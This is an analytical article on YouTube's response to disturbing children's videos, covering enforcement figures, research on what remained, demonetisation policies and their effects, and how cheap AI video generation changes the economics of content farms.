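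Two weeks later, in *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform*, Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, set a goal of increasing the number of people across Google working on content that might break its policies to more than 10,000 in 2018. Much of the press took this to mean 10,000 new moderators. Streaming Media's *YouTube Will Grow Video Moderation Team to Over 10,000 in 2018* pointed out that this was a total, and that Wojcicki hadn't said how many people already did the work, so outsiders couldn't tell how large the increase was. Fortune (2018) reported that some of the new moderators wrongly removed right-wing channels after a school shooting in Florida.

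### What YouTube's figures measure

Within two weeks YouTube published several sets of numbers, and news reports mixed them freely. They cover different actions over different periods.

| Figure | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 channels | Channels closed under the rules on endangering children, along with thousands of videos removed | The week or so before November 22 |
| 3 million videos | Videos that lost ads under the June rule on family characters | June to November 22 |
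| 500,000 videos | Further videos that lost ads once YouTube applied that rule more strictly | Up to November 22, on top of the 3 million |
| Nearly 2 million videos and more than 50,000 channels | Videos and channels "masquerading as family-friendly" that lost ads | The week before November 27 |
| More than 270 accounts and 150,000 videos | Accounts closed and videos removed in the wider clean-up | The week before November 27 |
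| Nearly 2 million videos reviewed, more than 150,000 removed | Violent extremism, with no connection to children's videos | June to early December |

The two channel figures differ so much because YouTube removed the 50 channels but only stopped the 50,000 from earning money. The 270 accounts are a separate count. AdNews' *YouTube 'removes 150k videos' as brand safety pressure mounts* printed a statement in which YouTube linked those closures to users who had made predatory comments on videos of children. Some of these users may also have run channels, but many were probably just commenters.

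Montgomery added the 3 million and 2 million videos to get 5 million. This is about right, though the total could be as high as 5.5 million. YouTube didn't say whether the latest 2 million included the 500,000 it had announced five days earlier. Quartz's *YouTube is cracking down on videos and comments that exploit children* gave only the 500,000, which makes the action look far smaller.

The last row of the table caused the worst confusion. YouTube's campaign against violent extremism happened to produce nearly the same two numbers as its campaign on children's videos. *YouTube Is Hiring Hundreds of People* (Chan, 2017) presented the extremism figures as part of YouTube's response to the scandal over the children's app.

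YouTube did not say how many disturbing videos remained, how many it had penalised by mistake, or how many views the penalised videos had drawn. Tubefilter, estimating from outside, thought the deleted videos might together have had 20 or 30 billion views. That is a rough guess, but the closures clearly reached some of the largest operators. Tubefilter reported that Webs and Tiaras, a channel with more than 3.7 billion views, seemed to be gone. Toy Monster was still up, but deletions had cut its total from 1.3 billion views to 86 million. The owner of a smaller channel, KiddieToysReview, lost a clip with 62 million views and complained that it had been acceptable for a year and was suddenly not. Meanwhile, copies of the Toy Freaks videos were already turning up on other channels.

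### How many disturbing videos researchers found afterwards

The best evidence on what remained comes from Papadamou and colleagues, who collected about 845,000 videos from the main YouTube site, at least partly in November 2018, a year after the clean-up. They searched for phrases from the Elsagate forum and from a forum that listed ordinary cartoons, added random and popular videos, and then followed YouTube's recommendations. Two of the researchers and a student labelled each video in a smaller sample of 4,797. They counted a video as disturbing if it targeted children aged one to five and contained material such as sexual hints, frightening scenes or children hitting each other. The labellers agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

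The team then trained a classifier on each video's title, tags, thumbnail and statistics. It was right 64 percent of the time when sorting videos into four categories, and 84.3 percent of the time with only two, appropriate and inappropriate. The two-category result was a modest improvement over labeling every video appropriate, which would have been right about 72 percent of the time on the same sample.

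In the full collection, the classifier marked 1.1 percent of 233,337 Elsagate-related videos and 0.5 percent of 154,957 other children's videos as inappropriate. To estimate how often a child might meet one, the researchers simulated a toddler who starts from a search result and taps ten recommendations at random. At least one inappropriate video appeared in 3.5 percent of the walks that started from Elsagate search phrases with the offensive words removed, and in 1.3 percent of those that started from other children's search phrases. At the lower rate, a child who took one such walk a day would have about a one-in-three chance of meeting an inappropriate video within a month.

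The real rates were probably higher. The researchers checked the 338 videos flagged during the walks by hand and found that 84.6 percent were disturbing. They also checked 300 of the 176,619 videos that the classifier had passed and found that 1.6 percent of these were disturbing too. At that rate, the classifier would have missed roughly 2,800 disturbing videos and caught fewer than 300. The 1.6 percent rests on about five videos, so it is uncertain, but even at a third of that rate, the classifier would have missed three times as many as it caught. If the missed videos were spread evenly across the walks, something like one walk in seven would have included a disturbing video. But the definition of "disturbing" was broad, and many of these videos were presumably milder than the ones that caused the scandal.

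Papadamou and colleagues also checked how many of the videos they had labelled disturbing were still available in May 2019. By then, 20.5 percent had gone offline and YouTube had age-restricted 6.9 percent of the rest, which left roughly three-quarters open to anyone. Those videos had been online for an average of 942 days, so a typical one was uploaded before the 2017 purge and survived it. This sample reveals little about how thorough the purge was, because it was collected later and could not include videos that YouTube had already deleted. It does show that the purge missed many disturbing videos and that YouTube was slow to remove them afterwards.

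Gkolemi, Markatos and colleagues (2022) rechecked the same videos in mid-2021 for *YouTubers Not madeForKids* and found that 58.8 percent of the 929 disturbing ones were still available. YouTube had closed 28.5 percent of the channels that had posted them, most often for spam and deception, probably because enforcing a spam rule doesn't require judging whether a cartoon will upset a young child.

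The same study tested whether a channel's description, keywords and country could identify disturbing channels before they had posted anything. Its model rated a randomly chosen disturbing channel as riskier than a randomly chosen suitable one about 87 percent of the time. The model is useful for deciding which new channels a person should look at first, but it makes far too many errors to close channels automatically.

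### What happened on the children's app

YouTube offers outside researchers no way to collect videos from YouTube Kids in bulk, so there is less evidence about the app than about the main site. The most direct study, *Bringing the Kid back into YouTube Kids* (Tahir et al., 2019), collected inappropriate videos from children's apps and platforms and trained software to flag them. It reported that children were watching "a noticeable percentage" of such videos, some of which already had millions of views, but that phrase is too vague to compare with the rates from the main site.

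Journalists kept finding unsuitable videos on YouTube Kids. In February 2018 the BBC's children's news programme, Newsround, found a video on how to sharpen knives and another showing *PAW Patrol* characters on a burning plane. A month later Business Insider found conspiracy videos. YouTube replied that "no system is perfect" and that the videos had averaged just over 100 views on the app, according to Fortune (2018). In March 2019 The Next Web's *YouTube's 'child safe' app is crawling with videos advocating suicide* (2019) described a cartoon that ran normally for nearly five minutes before a man appeared and told children how to cut their wrists. Somebody had spliced him into the cartoon, so a check of the title, thumbnail or opening scene would have missed him.

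After that, the reports moved from the YouTube Kids app to the main site. In 2021, Wired found dozens of grotesque animations there aimed at young fans of Minecraft and Among Us, but said this was not a direct repeat of Elsagate. Newsweek found similar videos in 2022 with drugs, murder and school shootings, and YouTube said none of them were on YouTube Kids. One reason may be the "made for kids" label, which YouTube introduced after the scandal and which a video now needs to appear in the app. Gkolemi and colleagues found the label on 25 percent of the channels with suitable videos but on only 3 percent of those with disturbing ones.

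The clean-up appears to have removed most of the violent and sexual cartoons from the children's app, and many of the largest operators from YouTube altogether. But many children watch the main site, so this helped them less than it might seem. Of the videos researchers examined that children aged eight and under had watched on YouTube, 27 percent were unsuitable for their age, according to Michigan Medicine's *Young Kids' YouTube Viewing Dominated by Consumerism, Ads*. Physical violence was the most common problem. "Unsuitable" is a looser standard than Elsagate, but the figure comes from real viewing histories.

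### The incentive outlasted the videos

YouTube's measures in 2017 made disturbing children's videos riskier to publish. An operator who put Elsa in a hospital bed could now lose ads or the channel, but operators who avoided recognisable violence did not face that risk. Both kinds of operator still earned more the longer a small child kept watching, and titles full of popular keywords still helped. Advertisers such as Adidas and Mars paused their spending, which gave YouTube a reason to act quickly, but they objected to specific videos, not to farms that published thousands of harmless ones.

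China targeted the people who made the videos. According to Techdirt's *YouTube Deals With Disturbing Content Disguised As Videos For Kids*, the government blocked search terms and shut at least one production company. The authorities announced a nationwide campaign in January 2018. Chinese reporters had found many clips copied from YouTube and others made at home, including some of children giving each other injections. Techdirt thought many of the videos originated in China, although the best-documented operators were in Vietnam and Canada. A government can close a company and punish its owners, which is harsher than anything a platform can do.

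The problem also persisted in China. In August 2026, the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) wrote about a mother who refused to let her seven-year-old look for cartoons on short-video apps after an earlier bad experience. The headline, *被AI"邪典"投喂的一代，儿童动画变成了"毒药"*, described a generation being fed "cult" videos by AI and said children's animation had become "poison". "Cult" videos is the Chinese term for the Elsagate genre.

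Unlike the old videos, which were cruel, the new ones are often strange. 张 (2026), in *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知*, an article from China's Science and Technology Daily, described an AI-made road-safety cartoon in which one of two children crossing a street turns into a balloon and floats away. The YouTube channel behind it opened in April 2025 and had uploaded more than 4,000 videos by May 2026, about ten a day. The Vietnamese operation had needed around 100 people. Some of the new channels also post lessons on mass-producing such videos and earning money from them.

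The rules of 2017 don't obviously forbid a scene of a child turning into a balloon, because it contains no violence, sex or stolen character. The New York Times' *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* reported that AI-made videos were easy to find even on YouTube Kids. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, told the newspaper that at worst such videos are so fantastical and attention-grabbing that they overload a child's mind.

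Cruel videos have also come back, for a different audience. Christian (2026) reported in September, in *Meta Is Allowing Horrifying AI-Generated Videos of Adults Beating Children*, that huge numbers of AI-generated videos of adults violently abusing children were spreading on Facebook, and that its owner, Meta, was removing very few of them.

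## Did cutting off advertising money shrink the farms?

The 2017 clean-up deleted the farms' worst videos but left advertising money in place as an incentive. Cutting off that money should have shrunk the farms more than deleting the videos did. YouTube tried to do so several times between 2017 and 2021, mostly because advertisers or regulators had complained about something else. The best evidence on how producers respond when their income falls comes from a privacy rule unrelated to farms.

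### Advertisers left, and YouTube reacted within days

On March 16, 2017, The Guardian reported that it had pulled its ads from Google and YouTube because they had appeared beside extremist material, according to MarTech's *Timeline*. The British government, in Google's largest market outside the United States, had found the same problem and summoned the company. Fortune (2017) reported that Google opened a review that Friday, apologised the following Monday and announced new policies on Tuesday. Google promised to hire many more staff and to remove ads from hateful content faster. Child safety groups had been complaining about videos on YouTube Kids since 2015 and were still waiting for YouTube to act.

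In *Expanded safeguards for advertisers* (2017), Google's chief business officer, Schindler, wrote that people uploaded more than 400 hours of video to YouTube every minute. By early April he told reporters that the affair had "always been a small problem". Ads beside extremist videos made up less than a thousandth of the advertisers' total, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Further Updates Ad Safeguards* (2017). He was probably right about the size, but one screenshot of its logo beside a terrorist can embarrass a company. Most farms are safe from this kind of pressure, because advertisers don't boycott YouTube over ads beside cartoons.

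Advertisers pulled spending again in November 2017 over disturbing children's videos. In February 2019, Disney, Nestlé and other companies paused theirs after a YouTuber drew attention to predatory comments under ordinary videos of children. YouTube responded by turning off comments on many videos of minors, which did little to change who got paid.

### The 2018 entry bar

The 2017 advertiser walkouts changed who could earn money on YouTube. YouTube chose its partners selectively when it launched the Partner Program in 2007, then removed nearly every barrier in 2012, according to *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* (Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh, 2023). In April 2017 it began requiring 10,000 views over a channel's lifetime. In January 2018 it replaced this with the current requirement of 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing a year, which applied to existing partners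 from February 20 (YouTube, 2018).

YouTube said only that a "significant number" of channels would lose their income. Of those, 99 percent had earned less than $100 in the past year, and 90 percent had earned less than $2.50 in the past month. Google (2018) told advertisers that the remaining channels made up more than 95 percent of YouTube's reach, so advertisers lost little reach when the others were dropped.

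The new rule could not affect the big farms because they had far more subscribers than it required. Toy Freaks, for example, had more than 8,500 times the minimum. YouTube acknowledged in its announcement that bad behaviour by a single large channel was a separate problem that it still had to work on.

The new requirement was a bigger obstacle for an operator's spare channels. At two minutes a view, a channel needed 120,000 views within a year, twelve times the old lifetime requirement. An operator with twenty sister channels would need 2.4 million views, spread evenly, before all of them could earn. With fewer applicants, people could also check more of them, which Abou El-Komboz and colleagues consider the main reason for the change.

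The researchers also measured the rule's effect on 484 German channels with between 900 and 1,200 subscribers, about 80 percent of which lost their place in the program. They used a regression discontinuity design, comparing channels just below 1,000 subscribers with those just above. A channel with 970 subscribers is much like one with 1,030, so a sudden gap in behaviour at 1,000 probably comes from the rule. In the six months before the rule, the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups.

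In the six months after the change, the channels that lost access to advertising money uploaded about 2.8 fewer videos a month than those that kept it, a large gap given that the average channel in the sample uploaded 3.2. They also used about 25 fewer different keywords a month, which suggests they covered a narrower range of topics. Their share of likes among all likes and dislikes was 4.8 percentage points lower, though the statistical evidence for that is weaker.

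Most of these creators had lost almost no money. The researchers think many were reacting to the loss of status, partly because the drop in uploads was concentrated among experienced creators. The drop was also concentrated among channels that put at least one of the most popular keywords on every video. A platform might be glad to lose some of those channels, but ordinary gaming channels use popular keywords too. YouTube had dropped most of these creators because their channels were small, regardless of what their videos were like.

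The result covers only channels that stayed on YouTube, and about 46 percent of the original sample had left by late 2020. The researchers also had to estimate viewing hours by assuming that people watched half of each video. A hobbyist with 970 subscribers may respond to losing ad money quite differently from a business with fifty channels.

### A market in ready-made channels

Google had told advertisers that its new signals were "hard-to-game". In *Behind the Tube*, Chu, Arunasalam and colleagues found people gaming them openly. The researchers collected 8,481 posts from eleven forums and 1,352 listings from five websites that sold YouTube accounts. The number of listings jumped at 1,000 subscribers, and sellers often mentioned that the channel already qualified for payment. Prices ranged from $10 to more than $500,000.

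The $10 channel had 3,840 subscribers but had drawn fewer than ten views a month since January 2020, so its buyer would have met the subscriber requirement but still lacked nearly all of the 4,000 recent watch hours. Hours were harder to buy than subscribers, though other sites also sold views. In an example by Chu and colleagues, 30,000 views cost $8.40. At that price, a new channel could reach 4,000 hours with 120,000 fake two-minute views for about $34, provided that YouTube didn't notice.

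Other operators avoided YouTube's checks by having a multi-channel network collect the money. These companies manage many channels, receive their YouTube income and pass it on after taking a cut. Some creators whom Google had banned from its advertising payments joined a network and started earning again. One reported keeping about 70 percent.

Some operators earned money outside YouTube. They uploaded a clip from a popular film with a link that supposedly led to the whole film. The link led to a site where viewers saw advertisements, were asked for payment or had their personal details collected. Demonetization can't stop this, because the operators use YouTube only to find viewers. Chu and colleagues didn't try to measure how common any of these methods were, and they read only public forums, so the extent of the trade is unknown.

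Honest creators also look for income elsewhere. *Staying for Discovery, Monetizing Elsewhere* (2026) describes creators as responding to the stricter payment rules YouTube set after the 2017 boycott by staying on the site to be discovered while earning their money on other services.

Nursery-rhyme farms have fewer ways to earn money besides advertising. Toddlers don't follow links to film sites or pay for memberships, and since 2020 YouTube has disabled donations, memberships and merchandise on made-for-kids videos. These farms depend heavily on advertising, so they should be the most sensitive to cuts in ad revenue.

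### The 2019 settlement over children's data

The largest cut in advertising money resulted from a privacy case. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) bars online services aimed at children under 13 from collecting personal information without a parent's verifiable consent. Since 2013 this has included the identifiers that advertisers use to follow people from site to site. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, and New York's attorney general alleged that YouTube had collected such data on children's channels. Google and YouTube agreed to pay $136 million to the FTC and $34 million to New York, according to the FTC's *Google and YouTube Will Pay Record $170 Million* (2019).

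On the day of the settlement, September 4, 2019, YouTube announced that it would treat everyone watching a children's video as a child. From January 1, 2020, advertisers could still choose these videos by topic or channel, but they could no longer target the person watching. YouTube also ended comments and notifications on these videos. The settlement introduced the requirement that creators declare whether their videos are made for kids, and the FTC warned that they could face penalties of up to $42,530 for each video they failed to declare. YouTube expected a "significant business impact" on these creators and promised $100 million over three years for original children's programmes.

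YouTube doesn't publish advertising prices, so the size of the cut is uncertain. *COPPAcalypse* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) includes data from one children's creator whose prices fell by 73 percent. Some channels that switched off personalised ads as a trial before the deadline lost 60 to 90 percent of their advertising revenue. Revenue at WildBrain Spark, a children's video company, fell by 40 percent, according to Whyte's *YouTube to demonetize ‘low quality’ kids content*.

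The ban was also not fully effective. *Marketing to Children Through Online Targeted Advertising* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers managed to place personalised ads on children's videos, contrary to YouTube's promise.

### What the pay cut did to children's channels

The 2020 change works as a natural experiment because it cut the pay of nearly all children's channels at once, good and bad alike, and left other channels alone. Johnson and colleagues followed 5,066 leading American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. Of these, 697 had published only children's videos before the settlement, 597 had published a mixture and 3,772 had published none. The researchers then compared how the groups changed, a method called difference-in-differences:

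effect = (children's channels after − before) − (other channels after − before)

Suppose children's channels go from ten videos a month to nine while other channels go from ten to eleven. The estimated effect is a drop of two videos a month, because without the change the children's channels would presumably have grown like the rest. The study makes this comparison using the logarithm of weekly uploads. It treats the last four months of 2019 separately because creators already knew the change was coming.

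| | All children's channels | Smallest quarter | Largest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos released | −18% | −24% | −11% |
| Views | −20% | −36% | No significant change |
| New subscriptions | −25% | −46% | No significant change |

Among channels that had made only children's videos, 17.5 percent released nothing in 2020, compared with about 5 percent of the others. More than a third of mixed channels stopped making children's videos and continued with their other videos.

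The videos that children's channels still made were cheaper to produce. *COPPAcalypse*, in the version published in *Management Science*, reports that the share of original videos fell by 9 percent, the share with hand-written captions by 28 percent and viewers' ratings by 9 percent. The researchers counted a video as original if less than half of its transcript repeated the channel's earlier ones, so a compilation of last year's songs did not count. Because the channels also uploaded fewer videos, their output of original videos fell by about a quarter.

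Some of the extra compilations may have been useful. YouTube had also stopped people from saving children's videos to playlists, which gave a parent who wanted an hour of songs a reason to prefer one long video. Still, a payment cut that pushes producers towards compilations is a poor way to curb farms.

The study doesn't sort channels by quality, so it can't show directly whether good or bad ones suffered more. Channel size is a poor measure of quality, since a small channel may be run by a lazy copier or a gifted teacher. But there is no sign that the cut spared good channels. Educational channels reduced their output and lost views much as others did. In a separate study of 1,676 educational channels, Kircher and Foerderer found that uploads fell by about 10 percent. The largest channels, which were as big as a successful farm, kept their views.

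Lost advertising money was only part of the cause, because YouTube stopped using personal data to recommend children's videos at the same time. Johnson and colleagues can't separate the two effects. Lost recommendations probably explain much of the fall in small channels' views, since recommendations made without personal data tend to favor videos that are already popular. Lost income is a more natural explanation for the fall in captions.

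The study is strong evidence about established children's producers but much weaker evidence about farms, because of which channels it sampled. Every channel was already publishing before September 2019, so the study can't show whether new farms opened more slowly afterwards. The researchers drew the channels from a list of the most-subscribed in June 2021, which excludes those that had collapsed by then. For the originality measure, they also had to drop the 5 percent of channels with the most uploads, which is where one would look for farms.

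If prices really fell by about 73 percent, an 18 percent fall in output is small. Johnson and colleagues suggest that some producers had other income, such as licensed toys or advertising on YouTube Kids, which had never carried personalised ads. Channels could also keep up their schedules for almost nothing by reusing old material.

### Withdrawing pay from low-quality children's videos, 2021

In October 2021, YouTube said it would consider quality when deciding whether to pay children's channels. It had developed its quality principles with child development specialists and already used them for recommendations and for admission to its children's app. From November, a channel made up mostly of low-quality children's videos could be removed from the Partner Program, and individual low-quality videos could lose some or all of their ads.

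The examples in the announcement were heavily commercial videos and videos that encouraged bad behaviour. The list YouTube now enforces also covers titles stuffed with children's keywords and familiar characters in strange or risky situations. It includes videos too confusing to follow as well, which YouTube says are often mass-produced or automatically generated.

Unlike the earlier changes, this rule distinguishes between a good children's channel and a bad one of the same size. It would have caught many of the Elsagate videos, even when they weren't cruel enough to remove. But a competent song about a duck driving a bus would probably pass, since it is easy to follow and teaches nothing false. YouTube needs its separate rule against repetitive content, which it has since renamed and clarified, to stop paying for the twenty-sixth version of that song.

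YouTube contacted creators who might be affected but didn't say how many there were, and it doesn't appear to have published how many lost their income. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the rule shrank the farms.

The rule also depends on YouTube knowing that a video is for children. An operator who declares this loses personalised ads, so dishonest operators have a reason not to declare it. Gkolemi and colleagues suspected that so few disturbing channels carried the label partly because some operators wanted to avoid a quick check.

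### Cheap videos survive a pay cut best

The reason that a general pay cut is so blunt comes down to simple arithmetic:

views needed to break even = 1,000 × cost of the video ÷ revenue per thousand views

The table uses invented costs and assumes that revenue per thousand views falls from $2.00 to $0.54, a cut of 73 percent.

| Video | Cost to make | Views needed at $2.00 | Views needed at $0.54 |
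|---|---|---|---|
| Original animated song | $3,000 | 1,500,000 | about 5,600,000 |
| Filmed craft lesson | $300 | 150,000 | about 556,000 |
| Old songs shuffled into an hour | $10 | 5,000 | about 19,000 |

Each video needs 3.7 times as many views as before. The compilation needs 14,000 more views, which a farm can hope to get. The animator needs four million more and will probably stop, or start making compilations. This matches what Johnson and colleagues observed, and it suggests that paying everyone less makes the farm's methods relatively more attractive.

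Advertising income doesn't always encourage copying. *Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2024) found that YouTubers who gained more room for advertisements made their videos less like their competitors'. Viewers dislike ads and can leave for a similar channel, so a channel with more ads benefits from being different. This effect is probably weaker with two-year-olds, who don't compare channels, but the finding is a reason to doubt that cutting advertising income improves the videos that remain.

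Payment cuts deter operators who need many small channels to start earning quickly, and they can hurt those whose videos reviewers recognise as bad. They have little effect on farms that already have large audiences, and none on farms that earn their money on other sites. Much of the harm falls on honest producers, especially small channels and those who spend a lot on each video.

Another drawback of a higher entry bar is that it protects channels already in the program. When YouTube doubles the viewing requirement for new applicants in February 2027, existing channels will be exempt, which should make them more valuable to people who buy and sell accounts.

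## What changes when a video costs almost nothing to make?

A general pay cut favours the cheapest videos. Until recently, the cheapest way to make a video was to reuse an old one, but reshuffled songs resemble each other, and YouTube may stop paying for near-duplicates. Generative tools have largely removed this drawback for farms, because a new song with new pictures now costs about as much as a reshuffled compilation, and sometimes less.

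### A simple model of a channel's profit

The following formula for one channel's profit is illustrative, and it leaves out income from outside the platform:

profit = n × (v × r / 1000 − c) − F

Here n is the number of videos the channel publishes before the platform cuts it off, v is the average views per video, r is the revenue per thousand views, and c is the cost of making one video. F is the cost of a new account, whether the operator buys a channel or builds one up until it qualifies for payment.

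Platforms can influence four of these five quantities. They can lower n by closing channels sooner, lower v by recommending videos less, lower r by cutting pay, and raise F by making it harder for new channels to qualify. The companies that sell video models, including YouTube's owner, Google, now largely determine c and are competing to lower it.

### What a three-minute song costs

In Google Cloud's late November 2026 price list, the cheapest video model, Veo 3.1 Lite, costs 3 cents for a second of silent video at 720p, an ordinary resolution for phones. The older Veo 2 still costs 50 cents a second at that resolution. Prices of newer models have been falling too. Google cut one version of Veo 3.1 from 15 to 10 cents a second in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google's Veo 3.1 Lite cuts video generation costs by more than half*.

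At the November prices, an operator could make a three-minute nursery rhyme in several ways.

| Method | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1, with sound | 180 seconds × $0.40 | $72.00 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, with sound | 180 seconds × about $0.07 | about $12.50 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite, silent, plus a generated song | 180 seconds × $0.03 + $0.08 | $5.48 |
| Half a minute of the same clips on repeat, plus a song | 30 seconds × $0.03 + $0.08 | $0.98 |
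| Twelve still images, plus a song | 12 × $0.034 + $0.08 | $0.49 |

These costs assume that the operator keeps every clip. An operator who generates four versions and keeps the best would pay about $22 for the $5.48 song. The table also leaves out the operator's time, which may now cost more than the pictures, although software agents can do some of the planning and posting.

Prices probably can't keep falling this fast. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026), a study of the environmental footprint of AI video, estimates that an eight-second clip from a mid-range commercial model takes $0.30 to $1.20 worth of rented hardware. Google charges $0.24 for eight silent seconds of Veo 3.1 Lite. The models differ, but the comparison suggests that the cheapest prices are already close to the cost of the computing. Some operators pay nothing, however, because YouTube offers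 free access to Veo through a tool for remixing Shorts.

### Two channels compared

Suppose a small studio publishes 20 hand-animated songs at $3,000 each, and they average 4.5 million views. A farm publishes 1,000 generated songs at $5.50 each, and they average 20,000 views. Each earns $1 per thousand views and pays $300 for its account. All these figures except the $5.50 are assumptions. The $300 is particularly uncertain because prices for ready-made channels vary widely.

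hand-animated: 20 × ($4,500 − $3,000) − $300 = $29,700

generated: 1,000 × ($20 − $5.50) − $300 = $14,200

The studio needs 3 million views to recover the cost of a song, and the farm needs 5,500. The next table changes one assumption at a time and adds a farm whose videos cost nothing.

| Change | Hand-animated channel | Generated, $5.50 a video | Generated, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $29,700 | $14,200 | $19,700 |
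| Pay halves for everyone | −$15,300 | $4,200 | $9,700 |
| Average views fall by 90 percent | −$51,300 | −$3,800 | $1,700 |
| A new account costs $3,000 | $27,000 | $11,500 | $17,000 |
| The platform closes the channel after 10 videos | $14,700 | −$155 | −$100 |

Halving everyone's pay ruins the studio but leaves both farms profitable, much as the evidence on children's channels suggests. After the 90 percent fall in views, the farm that spends $5.50 on each video loses $3.50 per upload, so its operator should stop. The farm with free videos still earns $2 per upload and can make up the lost income by publishing ten times as many.

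When c is zero, the formula becomes n × v × r / 1000 − F. The farm makes money once its total views, across any number of videos, earn more than the cost of the account. In the example, that takes 300,000 views. The only remaining deterrents are how soon the platform detects the channel, how many people it lets the videos reach, what it pays and how much a replacement account costs.

Detection speed and account cost matter mostly in combination. If a farm makes videos for free and pays $300 for an account, it breaks even after 15 uploads, which takes a day and a half at ten a day. With a $3,000 account it needs 150 uploads, so the platform has 15 days to find it before it breaks even. A platform that can't detect farms quickly could make accounts expensive, but honest newcomers would pay the same price.

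When a video costs almost nothing to make, pay has to fall very far to matter. The teenager in Burkina Faso earned less than a tenth of a cent per thousand views from his fake video of a coup in France. A farm with staff could not survive on that rate, but he had presumably spent very little on the video, so he roughly broke even.

### Living on rare hits

In the example, every generated song gets 20,000 views, but on most platforms a few videos get nearly all the views. If one generated song in 500 gets 10 million views and the other 499 get 100 each, the average is still about 20,000, so the farm's expected profit hardly changes. Making 500 songs costs the farm $2,750, and the single hit earns $10,000. The same 500 attempts would cost the studio $1.5 million, so its songs have to succeed much more often.

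*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a report for the algorithm-investigation group AI Forensics, calls this approach "brute force", a term it takes from the news site 404 Media. An operator tries many videos at random until one works, as a thief might try every combination of a lock. The comparison understates the operator's advantage, because once a video succeeds, the operator can copy its format, and later attempts are no longer random.

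Rare hits also make closures a weaker deterrent than they appear. If the platform closes every channel after 100 videos, about 82 percent will close without a hit and lose roughly $840 each, so most of the closed channels in its records will be failures. But an operator with 20 such channels has a 98 percent chance of at least one hit and can expect a total profit of about $23,000.

Withholding payment would work better. A hit draws attention to a channel, and YouTube pays after a delay, so reviewers have some time to check the channel before the money goes out. This requires far fewer checks than reviewing every upload. It fails if the channel looks acceptable when it is reviewed, or if the operator earns money from links and sponsors instead.

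A network of more than two dozen YouTube channels fits this pattern, though it posted politics rather than nursery rhymes. *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, describes how the channels used artificial presenters and automated narration. Their videos resembled news reports and sometimes included invented events, such as destruction that never happened. The channels varied greatly in size, but together they had nearly 2 billion views and close to 2 million subscribers, or about a thousand views per subscriber. Few people watch a thousand videos from one network, so YouTube's recommendations probably supplied much of the audience.

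### How many videos people generate

No public register counts AI videos. Coignion and colleagues made the most detailed estimate available in order to work out how much electricity AI video consumes. They collected the public feed of Sora, OpenAI's video service, over 54 days between February and April 2026 and found 3.3 million videos. They also checked the counter on HeyGen's homepage about every five minutes for about three months, and it rose by 304,000 a day. For six other services, they took figures from the companies' own statements and converted them into yearly rates.

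| Service | Basis of the estimate | Videos per year |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine (xAI) | 1.245 billion clips in 30 days, divided by four | 3.8 billion |
| Veo in Flow (Google) | 275 million in five months | 660 million |
| Higgsfield | More than 800 million items in six months, about 35 percent of them videos | 560 million |
| MiniMax | More than 600 million in about 17 months | 430 million |
| Kling (Kuaishou) | About 30 million a month at the end of 2025 | 360 million |
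| Vidu (Shengshu) | More than 400 million in about 18 months | 267 million |
| HeyGen | Homepage counter | 111 million |
| Sora (OpenAI) | Public feed | 22 million |

The total is about 6.2 billion videos a year. Nearly all of it comes from the six companies' statements, and the researchers measured only about 2 percent directly. More than 60 percent comes from xAI, which counts every rendered clip. Its service, Grok Imagine, makes about four versions for each request, so the researchers divided its count by four. Without the division, the count would be about 15 billion clips a year.

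Some videos may be counted twice, because Higgsfield and HeyGen also sell access to other companies' models. Others are missing because ByteDance, one of the largest providers, publishes no count. The researchers treat 6.2 billion as a low estimate and allow for up to 9.5 billion. The market also changes within months. OpenAI closed Sora's app and website in April 2026, shortly after the researchers stopped collecting data.

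YouTube said in April 2025 that it received more than 20 million uploads a day, or about 7.3 billion a year. The number of clips generated in a year is similar, but nobody knows what share of them people upload anywhere, and many are rejected versions or private jokes. Generated clips are also much shorter. Coignion and colleagues estimate that they average 6.5 seconds, while the videos in a random sample of YouTube averaged 615 seconds, so the year's generated clips contain about 1 percent as much footage as YouTube's uploads. A video for a three-minute song would need about 28 clips of average length but would count as one upload.

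The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much of YouTube is artificial, and it excludes two cheap formats that farms use, talking presenters and slideshows of generated images. It does show that farms will not run short of material. One-thousandth of the yearly output, 6.2 million clips, would be enough for about 220,000 three-minute songs.

### How much of it viewers meet

The best-known survey comes from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software and gains publicity from alarming numbers about video. Its staff checked the top 100 trending YouTube channels in every country in October 2025 for AI slop. *Going down the tubes* (Down, 2025), in The Guardian, reported that 278 of the 15,000 channels contained only slop. Together, those 278 had more than 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers, and Kapwing estimated their income at about $117 million a year. At least 18 slop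 channels have since disappeared or lost their videos, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube has banned some slop channels* (2026).

The view and subscriber counts come from public counters, so they are fairly reliable. The choice of channels is less reliable, because Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* describes it only as manual research and doesn't mention a second person checking it. Trending lists also favour growing channels, so the share among established channels may be lower.

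Kapwing's income figure is its weakest. Kapwing took the midpoint of the earnings range published by Social Blade, a site that estimates income from views. For the most-viewed channel, India's Bandar Apna Dost, this gave $4.25 million on 2.07 billion views, or about $2 per thousand. But many slop channels publish Shorts, which usually pay far less than long videos, and Kapwing couldn't tell which channels were in the Partner Program. At 10 cents per thousand views, the same channel would have earned about $207,000.

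Even that would be a remarkable return. Bandar Apna Dost had published just over 500 videos, mostly of a realistic monkey in human situations, so each averaged around 4 million views. Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean channel in which pets defeat wild animals, had 2.02 billion views from 140 videos, or about 14 million each. Both channels are hits, and a survey of trending channels can't include the farms that failed, so it doesn't show how many attempts there were for each success.

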